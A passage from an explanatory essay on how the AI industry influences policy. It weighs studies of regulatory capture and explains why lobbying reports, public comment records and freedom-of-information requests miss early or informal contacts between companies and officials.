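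The researchers write that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs", and it does not test whether any mechanism changed a law. Many of the things they counted, such as lobbying and hyping a product, can happen without producing a bad policy, so they are not necessarily capture. The paper nevertheless concludes that the industry's influence is so corrosive that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. That may be right, but it does not follow from the counts.

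The list is probably more useful than the total. Birhane and colleagues found many reports of companies disregarding laws or interpreting them in contentious ways, particularly on copyright, privacy, competition and labour. Studies of lobbying miss this route to influence, in which a company does something that may be illegal and leaves governments to decide whether to stop it. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees compared it to Uber, which disrupted taxi regulators until they had to legalise the service.

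The researchers also recorded how people justified the conduct. They found justifications in 49 articles. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it amounts to red tape (15). Officials sometimes adopted the industry's arguments, especially the one about competitiveness. This is consistent with agenda-setting, but officials who want economic growth have their own reasons to talk about competitiveness.

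### Conversations that leave no record

Companies can influence a policy earlier than any of these methods would detect. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) cites extensive research showing that organised groups influence rules both before and during the formal comment period. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, from a European think tank, thought the very early stage might matter most, because it determines what the draft law looks like. A company that helps to frame a draft can later send a short, polite comment supporting it, and Tran and colleagues would count few citations in that comment.

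Some federal policies are made without public comment. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that agencies were still using legal exceptions to issue rules without asking for comments. Executive orders don't require a comment period, so even a perfect study of public comments would miss the June 2 order and the voluntary framework, the main federal policy on testing frontier models.

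Lobbying reports miss much of this too. American law generally treats an employee as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for the company over three months. A chief executive who phones the president a few times a year falls well below that. A company that reports contact with the White House does not have to name the official or disclose what it asked for, including whether it supported or opposed a law.

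Interviews and journalism provide the closest view of these conversations, but what they reveal depends on who talks, as the conflicting accounts of the cancelled signing showed. The drafting of the European code is similarly hard to study because outsiders have no minutes of the provider workshops. Company funding of academics is easier to study because researchers can at least look for the grants.

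Requiring officials to disclose their meetings with lobbyists would help a little. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought this would be only slightly effective, and most of the experts doubted that transparency rules would be enough. A list of meetings would give researchers the dates they need to show that a request came before a decision, but it would not include the request itself, and lobbyists could avoid disclosure by talking to officials over dinner instead.

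Internal documents are better evidence, but they become public late. The Washington Examiner obtained its documents about Matheny's hiring through a freedom-of-information request and published its story almost four years after he left the White House. Presidential records take even longer, because the public can generally request them only five years after the president leaves office. Any official record of Trump's calls in May 2026 is therefore unlikely to become available before January 2034.
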